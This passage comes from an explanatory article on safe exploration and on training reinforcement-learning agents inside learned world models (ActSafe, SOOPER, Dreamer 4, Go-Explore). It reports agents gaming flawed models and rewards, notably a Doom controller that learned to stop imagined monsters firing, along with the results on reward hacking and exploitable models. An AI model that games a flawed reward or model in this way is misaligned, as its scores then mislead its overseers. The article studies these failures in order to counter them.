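As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe executes from the first episode onwards has a true expected cost within the budget. They also prove that, after enough episodes, ActSafe's return comes within ε of the best it could reach by expanding the safe set step by step. The number of episodes needed can be very large. In their bound, halving ε at least quadruples it, and doubling the length of each episode multiplies it by at least 64.

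The proof requires at least one safe policy before learning begins. Without one, the agent has nothing it may execute. If designers supply a policy they wrongly believe is safe, the agent can exceed the budget in the first episode. If the policy is safe but very cautious, the agent may never find a series of small steps from it to a useful one. The researchers suggest getting the first policy from a simulator or recorded demonstrations, so the guarantee depends partly on that source.

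The second requirement is calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the true dynamics must lie inside the set of plausible models. A Gaussian process satisfies this if its similarity function k can describe the true dynamics and their complexity has a known bound. Neural networks have no such guarantee. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a single network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. An ensemble can also be overconfident. If all five of the robot's predictors have learned from plastic cups, all five may predict that the glass bounces. The worst case among their predictions is then a bounce, so the pessimistic cost is zero and ActSafe puts the push in its safe set.

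The dynamics and the cost must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the state or action changes the result by no more than a known multiple of that change. This lets the agent infer that a slightly harder push is nearly as safe as a gentle one. The assumption suits a glass sliding along a worktop, but at the edge of a shelf, one more millimetre can make the glass fall. If designers choose a multiple large enough to cover the edge, D becomes so large that almost no new policy qualifies, while a multiple that suits the worktop can let the agent admit a policy that pushes the glass off the shelf.

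Finally, the analysis assumes that the cost function is known. If that function counts collisions but not broken glass, the agent can stay within its budget while breaking glasses to gain information. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extend the mathematics to a cost function that the agent learns, by adding a margin for the agent's uncertainty about the cost, but someone still has to decide what the cost should measure.

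### From the theorem to neural networks

According to As and colleagues, their idealised algorithm is hard to implement with continuous states and actions, so both versions they tested use approximations.

| | Theorem | Small control tasks | Tasks with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | Gaussian process | Gaussian process | Ensemble of neural world models |
| Worst-case cost | Maximum over all plausible models | Highest cost among sampled trajectories | Predicted cost plus a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement, tuned by hand |
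| Safety result | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | No cost in ten episodes of exploration | Far fewer violations than rival methods |

The small tasks were a pendulum, which incurred a cost if it swung too fast, and a pole on a cart, which incurred one if the cart moved too far from the centre. The pendulum's cost budget was zero. ActSafe incurred no cost in either task. Costs were incurred by a version that planned with the average model and by OPAX, an earlier method that seeks uncertainty without a safety limit. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower task reward than the other two.

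The researchers tested ActSafe on camera images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box among hazards. Each run lasted five million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps with a safety cost budget of 25. For the first 200,000 steps, or 4% of the run, the agent collected data with no safety limit. The researchers explain that a network with random initial weights cannot keep an agent safe, and they compare this warm-up to data collection in a supervised setting. After the warm-up, ActSafe incurred much lower safety costs than LAMBDA, an earlier method, and earned slightly less reward.

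ActSafe did far better than an agent that followed only the task reward on three harder versions of the tasks, which gave almost no reward until the robot succeeded. It exceeded its budget once.

The theorem therefore does not cover the neural version, which is the one that scales. The theorem assumes a safe starting policy and a calibrated band, but the neural version starts with 200 episodes of unrestricted behaviour and sets its band to a hand-tuned multiple of disagreement. The evidence for it is experimental and comes entirely from simulators.

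Another experiment replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a "safe" simulator. The researchers then changed the motor's gearing and the floor's friction. Without pessimism and a solver designed to stay inside the limit, the agent sometimes exceeded its budget after the change.

A safety limit can also speed up learning. In a version of the cart task with rare rewards, ActSafe explored well enough in a million steps because it had a smaller region to search, while OPAX needed 1.25 million.

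### Why a budget does not guarantee reversibility

A cost budget of 25 per episode still permits harm. In Safety Gym, the robot typically incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it hits an object or stands in a hazard zone. An agent could accumulate a total cost of 120,000 over the 4,800 episodes after the warm-up and still meet its constraint. That is acceptable for a simulated robot. Many real harms, such as wear on a motor, are also tolerable in small amounts, but breaking the only crystal glass is not tolerable even once.

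Because the budget applies to an expectation, it limits how often harm happens on average. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) sets the cost to 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure. With a budget of 0.01, the robot may break the glass in one episode out of a hundred on average. A robot that uses the whole budget in every episode is still within the limit, but if the episodes are independent, the chance that the glass survives 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

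Adding costs together also hides whether the harm can be repaired. If each scuffed cup has a cost of 1 and a ruined heirloom has a cost of 25, scuffing 25 cups gives the same total as ruining the heirloom, even though the owner can wash or replace the cups.

Designers can set the budget to zero. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) separates budget tasks, which allow some cost, from binary tasks, in which the agent must never break the constraint. Even a zero budget prevents only the harms that the cost function measures. A robot that gets stuck under a sofa without hitting or breaking anything may incur no cost.

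*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) bases its safety condition on reversibility. The method first computes a return policy, the best available way back to a starting state. It then searches for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the probability of returning above a threshold δ. In one grid world, an agent with δ = 1 did not move east, where the exploration bonuses were much higher, while an agent with a lower threshold did. Such a rule would let the household robot slide a cup, which it can slide back, but not push the glass. The robot would still have to judge from its model whether a way back exists, so this rule also needs calibrated uncertainty.

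ActSafe's theorem assumes something close to reversibility, because learning proceeds in episodes that each start again from the initial state. A simulator can return to that state, but a real kitchen cannot once a glass has broken.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

During ActSafe's first phase, the agent ignores its task, and Wendl and colleagues object that it may perform arbitrarily badly until the phase ends. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores while doing the task. It starts from a safe but mediocre prior policy, which designers obtain from a simulator or recorded data. The agent tries its own policy and switches to the prior policy before it risks exceeding the safety budget.

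Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far in the episode. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. Ignoring the discount factor, an action with a pessimistic future cost of 3 brings the total to 9, so the agent takes it. An action with a future cost of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over. The check has to come before the action because switching to a cautious policy afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, for example if the agent has already knocked a glass off a table.

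SOOPER lets the agent try anything, including dangerous behaviour, in its world model but not in the real world. An imagined rollout ends where the prior policy would have taken over in reality, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better. When the researchers removed this early ending, the agent continued to incur high safety costs in two tasks.

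The safety theorem and its assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, with the prior policy in place of the initial safe set. Wendl and colleagues' new result is a proof that regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. The prior policies were trained with SPiDR, which makes a policy more cautious where varied simulators disagree. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout learning in all five tasks, and in each task it did at least as well as every other method that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget when its actions were randomly disturbed by up to an eighth of their full range.

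The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre increased with the car's kinetic energy. The prior policy came from a simulator, and learning then continued on the car. In five repetitions SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget at every stage. This is better evidence than any simulated result for the claim that an agent can learn from real mistakes within a limit, although a toy car is easy to return to its start line after it hits a tyre. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with constraints that hold with high probability for particular states.

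*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to avoid searching for the worst plausible model. The method draws a finite number of plausible models and requires a policy to be safe in all of them. It also learned safely on real robots.

### How far the safe region can grow

All these agents collect data only where they already know it is safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how much of an environment such an agent can learn. They drop the budget and require that the agent never enter a forbidden state. Their feasible zone is a set of states and actions from which the agent can avoid forbidden states forever, whichever of the outcomes allowed by its model occur.

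A more accurate model allows a larger zone, which in turn supplies data to improve the model. The algorithm, called SEE, repeatedly finds the largest zone that the current model allows, explores all of it, and uses the results to rule out possible outcomes elsewhere. The process is at equilibrium when neither the zone nor the model changes any more.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce uncertainty outside it, and this requires some assumption of continuity. They use a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much the outcome can change when the state or action changes. Suppose an action inside the zone moves a cart to position 10, an untried action differs from it by 1, and L is 2. The untried action must then take the cart to a position between 8 and 12. If all those positions are safe, the action can join the zone. Without such a link, exploring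 inside the zone can't reduce uncertainty outside it, as with Young's hidden bit, which no amount of data from place A could reveal.

The researchers tested SEE on three small control problems and recorded no violations. The simplest problem involved an object moving along a line, with a grid of 1,271 combinations of position and speed. For this problem, they could compute the true maximum zone and compare it with the one SEE found.

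| Assumed Lipschitz constant (true value 1.73) | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by about 16% cut the agent's reach from the whole zone to a hundredth of it. Prior knowledge mattered as much. The initial model was exact in a small region around the object's resting point. Without this exact knowledge, SEE found 0.04% of the zone. In a pendulum task, it found 52% with the default settings and about 10% with a vaguer initial model. With a model of a unicycle steering round an obstacle, it found 96% without any exactly known region.

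The agent stayed safe in all these cases, but in the worst of them it learned almost nothing. If the assumed constant is below the true one, SEE can rule out what really happens, and the guarantee fails. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. They suggest estimating the true value statistically from the steepest changes in recorded data. The household robot's recordings come from the middle of a worktop, where a slightly harder push moves a cup slightly further. They contain no change as steep as the one at the edge of the shelf, and the robot could record one only by pushing something over the edge.

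## Training wholly inside a learned model, and how its errors are exploited

Most of the agents described so far collect at least some of their own data. An agent doesn't need to if other people have already recorded enough experience. It can learn a world model from the recordings, train its policy only on imagined rollouts, and act in the real environment only after training ends. This is the strictest kind of confinement, because the agent can't break anything outside the computer during training. But the policy may come to depend on something that is true only in the model.

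### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent for the video game Minecraft wholly inside a learned model of the game. Players gather materials in a large, randomly generated world and turn them into tools. Digging up a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires a furnace and a series of simpler tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

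The agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded for OpenAI. Its training had three phases.

1. It learns a world model. One network compresses each video frame into a smaller set of numbers. A second network learns to predict the next frame's numbers from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. It learns to imitate. The agent copies what the contractors did when they completed any of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. It also learns to predict when a task is complete, and this prediction becomes its reward.
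3. It practises in imagination. The world model, which no longer changes, generates rollouts. The learned reward scores them, and reinforcement learning improves the policy.

The training keeps the policy close to the recordings by starting every rollout from a recorded situation and penalizing the agent for differing too much from a frozen copy of its imitation policy. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model's predictions on an unselected sample of the recordings, because extra examples of success would have made those predictions too optimistic.

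The researchers then ran the finished agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of up to an hour. Each began in a new world with an empty inventory.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT, without practice in the game | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
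| Dreamer 4 before practice in imagination | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes, becoming the first agent to do so by learning only from recordings. The agents in the last two rows had the same data and world model, so comparing them shows the effect of practice in imagination. It barely changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points.

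VPT had about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4. OpenAI used the contractors' recordings to train a program that guessed the actions in 270,000 hours of web video, and VPT learned to imitate those videos. This version rarely got further than making a stick. A later version found diamonds after 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the game. Dreamer 4 therefore shows that an agent can find diamonds without practising in the game, though it succeeds less than 1% of the time.

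Hafner and colleagues also asked a human player to attempt 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in the best rival model. The researchers still call the model "far from a full clone of the game". Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the inventory sometimes change into others.

### Whose exploration the recordings contain

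Dreamer 4 took no risks during training because it learned from recordings of contractors who had already taken them. If a contractor walked into lava, the model learned about lava from the recording. The contractors lost little, since a Minecraft character comes back after dying. Hafner and colleagues see robots as the more important application, and they also trained a world model on 180 hours of robot recordings. Some of those came from people steering the robot and some from a policy that was still learning, and they include successes as well as failures that happened to real equipment.

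Curiosity cannot add data to a fixed dataset. An agent could still be rewarded for ensemble disagreement in imagined rollouts, but without new observations to reduce that disagreement, it could collect the same bonus indefinitely, as it could from a noisy television.

A model can learn the effects of actions partly by watching video instead of acting. Hafner and colleagues trained one model on video of all Minecraft's regions but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other regions, which include the lava-filled Nether. It achieved 76% of the benefit of training with actions for every region on one measure of image similarity and 80% on another. A model that had seen no video of the Nether made poor predictions there. Similarly, the household robot could learn about breaking glass from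 videos of other people's kitchens, if the videos showed someone dropping a glass.

### The imagined monsters that stopped firing

Seven years earlier, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) had trained an agent inside a much smaller world model in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They ran into a standard example of model exploitation, in which an agent chooses behaviour that scores well in an imperfect model but badly in the real environment.

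Their environment was a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The agent can only move left, move right or stay put, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the game. The researchers first recorded an agent that moved at random. One network learned from the recordings to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then evolved a very small controller inside this model by trying many versions and building on those that survived longest.

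In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements extinguished it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that nothing in the real game works like this.

Such tricks were easier to find because the controller received the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could learn which movements changed that state so that the model predicted no fireballs. The controller could also reach situations that were rare in the random recordings, where the model was least reliable.

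Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model more random. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over possible futures, and a temperature setting controls how the model samples from it. At a low temperature the model nearly always produces the most likely outcome, and above 1 it produces unlikely outcomes more often than their learned probabilities imply. The table gives average survival times, with standard deviations.

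| Temperature during training | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement, no training | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost to the limit in the model but did slightly worse than random movement in the real game. The monsters in that model never fired, whatever the agent did. The usual temperature formula raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, a temperature of 0.10 cuts that to about three in ten billion, while a temperature of 1.15 raises it to 13%. At 1.15, the agent had fireballs to dodge and couldn't count on a trick working the same way twice.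 This noisier model was harder than the real game, which explains why the agent scored higher in reality than in training.

Too much noise made the model too hard to learn from. At a temperature of 1.30, the average score in the real game fell, although the agent's results became more consistent. The score in the model dropped steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the best setting only by running the agents in the real game.

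A more basic limit of noise is that it only changes the probabilities of outcomes the model can already generate. If the household robot has learned only from plastic cups, a higher temperature will make the imagined glass bounce in more varied ways but will not make it shatter.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A policy search can exploit a model's errors without access to its hidden state. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that would each return 10 in reality, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 12.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be almost 13.9. The model's estimates are not too high on average, but the agent has selected the plan with the largest overestimate.

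*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes how optimisation tends to favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. The paper adds that a policy trained inside a learned model can keep that model's biases after release, even if it never uses the model again.

Larger models have not removed the problem. *HaWMPO* (2026) concerns general-purpose robot policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When such a policy trains in a video world model, hallucinated images can distort its rewards, so it may learn to exploit the model's biases instead of acting effectively. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) names model exploitation as the failure mode of using a world model to train or guide a policy.

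### A reversed ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. For a given task and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The household robot might have to clear a shelf. One policy lifts the drinking glass down, and the other sweeps it onto the floor and picks it up there. In reality the first policy returns 7 and the second returns 2, because the glass breaks. In a model where the glass bounces, the first still returns 7, but the second returns 9 because it is quicker. A robot trained in that model would learn to sweep. A model that overestimated every return by 3 would not be exploitable, because the definition concerns only the order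 of the policies, and that order would still be correct.

The paper's main theorem shows that exploitable pairs are almost impossible to avoid. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a set of policies that includes some policy along with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. The set then contains a pair in which the policy with the higher value in the model has the lower value in reality, unless the ranking of all the policies by value is the same in both, or all the policies have equal value in at least one of them.

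The proof is based on how small changes to the policy affect returns. Suppose the designers can adjust two of the robot's action probabilities. Raising the first by 0.01 adds 0.010 to the return in the model and 0.002 to the real return. Raising the second by 0.01 adds 0.002 in the model and 0.010 in reality. If they raise the first by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01, the return rises by 0.008 in the model and falls by 0.008 in reality, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. This method fails to find a reversed pair only if, for every policy, the best direction of change is the same in the model and in reality. The paper proves that the ranking of all policies is then the same in both.

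Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and for nearly deterministic policies. The proof generalises a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward instead of a flawed model. When the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, mild conditions guarantee that some useful flawed reward is safe, but the corresponding conditions don't guarantee this for world models.

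The theorem does not show that large or harmful reversals must occur, or that training will settle on the worse policy of a reversed pair. In the example with the two probabilities, each return changed by only 0.008, and the choice between the two policies would make no practical difference. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise meaningful safety concerns. The paper leaves environments with continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, to future work.

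### The safe horizon

A second theorem in the paper concerns the size of reversals. It calls a model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the model and reality disagree about the order and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model's one-step error, δ, is the largest amount by which it misjudges the probability of any event one step ahead, taken over every state and action. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

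H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the term 4ε/δ is 400 and (1 − ε)² is 0.81. The square root of their sum is about 20.02. Adding 1.1 and halving gives a safe horizon of about 10.6 steps.

| One-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 10.6 steps | 32.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 steps | 101 steps |

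A model ten times as accurate lets the agent look only about three times as far ahead. Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. To rule out reversals larger than 0.1 at that horizon, the one-step error would have to be below one in a million. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Dreamer 4, which receives only video frames, but the figure suggests how far the guarantee is from current practice.

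Because δ is a worst case, one unfamiliar object can make the safe horizon very short. If the robot's model assigns probability 1 to the glass bouncing, but the glass always shatters, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 0.1 is 1.1 steps, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. Designers also can't measure δ from recordings that contain no glass.

The formula is exact in the sense that, beyond the safe horizon, some model with that error does permit a larger reversal. A particular model may be much safer. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, tested how loose a related guarantee is. Theirs limits the gap between a policy's real and imagined returns:

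|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ e_r / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)e_d / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))).

Here e_r and e_d are the largest errors in the learned reward and dynamics. L_r, L_π and L_f bound how sharply the reward, the policy and the dynamics respond to small changes. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = L_f = 0.5, a reward error of 0.01 can shift the return by up to 0.10, and a dynamics error of the same size can shift it by up to 0.42.

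The limit held in all 525 test cases. The true gap was about 1/65 of the limit in the median case but reached 99.9% of it in the most extreme cases, so a designer can't assume that the limit is too high for a given robot. The formula also requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, which rules out abrupt changes such as the one at the edge of a shelf.

### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

The simplest remedy is to keep imagined rollouts short. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a five-step rollout stays correct 95% of the time, but a 50-step rollout only 61% of the time. Timor and colleagues credit Janner and colleagues with using short rollouts in 2019 to supplement an agent's real experience. Many methods, including Dreamer 4, also begin each rollout from a recorded situation. WoVR, one of the robot systems in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, starts from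 selected key frames of a task for the same reason.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation in an agent of this kind and found little. At every step, their agent imagines five candidate plans, each 15 steps long, and adjusts them to raise their predicted returns. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on a task in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon kept errors from building up and that replanning compensated for those that remained.

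This is evidence that exploitation need not be severe in practice, but it comes from a single task, and the researchers caution that models of other environments may be less accurate. Their agent was also less confined than Dreamer 4, because it gathered data in the environment throughout training. Whenever a plan led the agent somewhere unexpected, the model could learn from the result.

An agent that imagines only a few steps ahead needs another way to estimate what happens afterwards. It usually uses a value network, which learns to predict the remaining return but also makes errors. When Spieler and Behnke tested agents on a task where a simulated dog had to run, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns.

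Short rollouts also don't protect against an error in a single step. One push can knock the imagined glass off the shelf, and the model's mistake about what happens next is as serious at step 1 as at step 50.

### Penalties for disagreement

A second remedy is to discourage the policy from going where the model is uncertain. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe two influential methods from 2020. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward,

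r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the ensemble's disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends an imagined rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold, so the policy cannot collect any reward beyond that point.

Suppose sweeping the glass off the shelf has a predicted reward of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.3, while lifting it down has a reward of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.05. MOPO subtracts λ times the disagreement from the reward. With λ = 2, sweeping scores 0.4 and lifting scores 0.5, so the robot lifts the glass. Plan2Explore adds disagreement to the reward instead. An agent has reason to seek out disagreement if it can still collect data, and to avoid it otherwise. ActSafe combines seeking disagreement with avoiding it.

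The penalty would also keep the robot away from a harmless but unfamiliar rubber ball. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that such caution limits how far an agent can generalise beyond its recordings, which is one of the main reasons for using a world model. Spieler and Behnke gave two existing planners a penalty based on disagreement among value networks. One planner's scores fell in all three groups of tasks, and the other's improved slightly in two.

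The method also depends on disagreement being high where the model is wrong. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this by training models on recordings of one policy and checking them on recordings of others. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with five versions of one world model. It measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 when both put cases in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from the policy for the task but 0.027 when they were random, so disagreement on random actions gave almost no indication of where the model was wrong.

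A possible reason, found in the same study, is that imagined futures drifted towards situations in the training data and away from what really happened. A rollout can therefore be closer to the training data than the real events are, so the predictors disagree less about it.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a better result for a robotic world model. Error and disagreement both tend to grow as a rollout gets longer, which could by itself make them correlate. The study still found a correlation of at least 0.58 when it compared rollouts at the same depth. Disagreement also tracked errors within a rollout, rather than only identifying which rollouts were difficult. The measurements covered only ten episodes. Together, these results suggest that a disagreement penalty is useful near the recorded behaviour and unreliable far from it.

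### When every predictor is wrong in the same way

Even near the recordings, disagreement among an ensemble's members cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If the error of predictor k is c + u_k, where c is common to all the predictors and u_k is specific to predictor k, then c shifts every prediction equally and cancels out of the disagreement.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the consequences for panels of AI judges that score answers, and the same algebra applies to predictors of a number. Suppose there are K predictors whose errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. On average,

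disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

and

squared error of the average prediction = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With five predictors and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.80 and a squared error of 0.20 for the average prediction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, disagreement falls to 0.04 and the squared error rises to 0.96. The ensemble looks 20 times more certain, although its squared error is nearly five times larger. Using 100 predictors with the same correlation would reduce the squared error only to 0.95.

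The paper concludes that scores and disagreement alone cannot reveal a shared error of this kind; finding it requires an outside reference or a further assumption. For a world model, a real observation can be that reference. Plan2Explore gets real observations whenever it acts, so a shared error lasts only until the agent happens to test it. An agent that trains entirely on recordings cannot run such tests.

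If the household robot's predictors all predict that the glass will bounce, MOPO's penalty for sweeping it off the shelf is close to zero, and MOReL does not end the rollout. Training inside the learned model may even favour sweeping, because it is quicker. The first real glass to fall would correct the model, but only after the robot had started work in someone's kitchen.

### Repairing a model from human judgements

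People can provide an outside reference without the robot having to act. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who also worked on the exploitability theorem, point out that demonstrating a skill takes expertise, but almost anyone can see that an object should not pass through a wall. In their method, RENEW, a person picks the more physically realistic of two imagined clips.

People comparing clips of the agent have to be asked about realism. An error in a maze model might let the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. Someone asked which clip shows better performance might then choose the shorter one, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

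RENEW turns the answers into corrections as follows. For clips that contain a single transition, the model's probability of agreeing with the person is

P = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the transition the person chose and p₂ the probability it gives to the other. If the robot's model gives a shattering glass a probability of 0.2 and a bouncing one 0.6, P is 0.25. Training adjusts the model to raise P. If the two probabilities became 0.7 and 0.1, P would be 0.875. Each answer is new evidence about the world, which more imagined rollouts could not provide.

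A single comparison provides little information. Models trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million of them to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from an existing model and concentrates its comparisons where an ensemble disagrees. The researchers tested it on maze models that had each been trained on 500 transitions, using up to 1,600 comparisons. The table gives the share of transitions the models predicted correctly.

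| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | Questions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. The researchers suggest that random questions can overwrite what the model already predicted correctly.

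In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules answered every question in place of human annotators, who would make mistakes. The environments were small grids and simple control tasks. The researchers measured how well the repaired models predicted, but did not train agents in them to see whether exploitation had decreased.

RENEW's way of choosing questions also tends to miss mistakes that all the predictors in an ensemble share. If they all agree that the imagined glass bounces, RENEW is unlikely to show anyone the clip, even though a person would reject it at once. Adding some random questions, or clips of the trained policy's planned actions, would give people a better chance of catching a shared mistake.

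Another way to repair a model is to collect real data with the updated policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot-training system, World-VLA-Loop, that feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into its world model because a fixed model fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits. Those rollouts can correct the model only if they are collected outside it, so a partly trained policy has to act in the real environment, and the agent is no longer fully confined.

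## Exploring in simulators that can be reset

In a hand-built simulator that models fracture, the household robot can push a drinking glass off the shelf and see it shatter. The simulator can then restore the intact glass by loading a saved copy of its earlier state, so the mistake wastes only a little computing time.

Most agents reset the simulator only to return to the start after each episode. The best-known method that restores states from the middle of an episode is Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs published in 2019 and revised in 2021.

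### How Go-Explore works

The team tested Go-Explore on two Atari games that most earlier agents had failed at. Montezuma's Revenge can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Pitfall has 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so earlier agents learned to do almost nothing.

The first phase searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions.

1. It groups states into cells. The algorithm shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that look identical at that size as one cell.
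2. It keeps an archive. Each entry holds a saved simulator state, the actions that led to it, the score and the number of steps.
3. It chooses a cell, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
4. It restores the saved state of that cell.
5. It explores from there with random actions for 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action.
6. It updates the archive with any new cells. It also replaces an old entry if it has found a route to that cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps. Then it returns to step 3.

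This phase uses no neural network. It produces a fixed list of actions, which works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time.

The second phase, robustification, trains a network to cope with randomness. The simulator now delays the start by a random amount and sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of performing the new one. The agent begins near the end of a recorded trajectory and practises until it scores at least as well as the recording. The starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until the agent can play from the beginning.

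### Detachment and derailment

*Go-Explore* attributes the failure of curiosity rewards in these games to two problems. The first, detachment, is losing track of a promising area. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then wanders into the eastern one and explores all of it. The agent has already used up the novelty bonus along the way to the unexplored half of the western maze, and its network may have forgotten the route.

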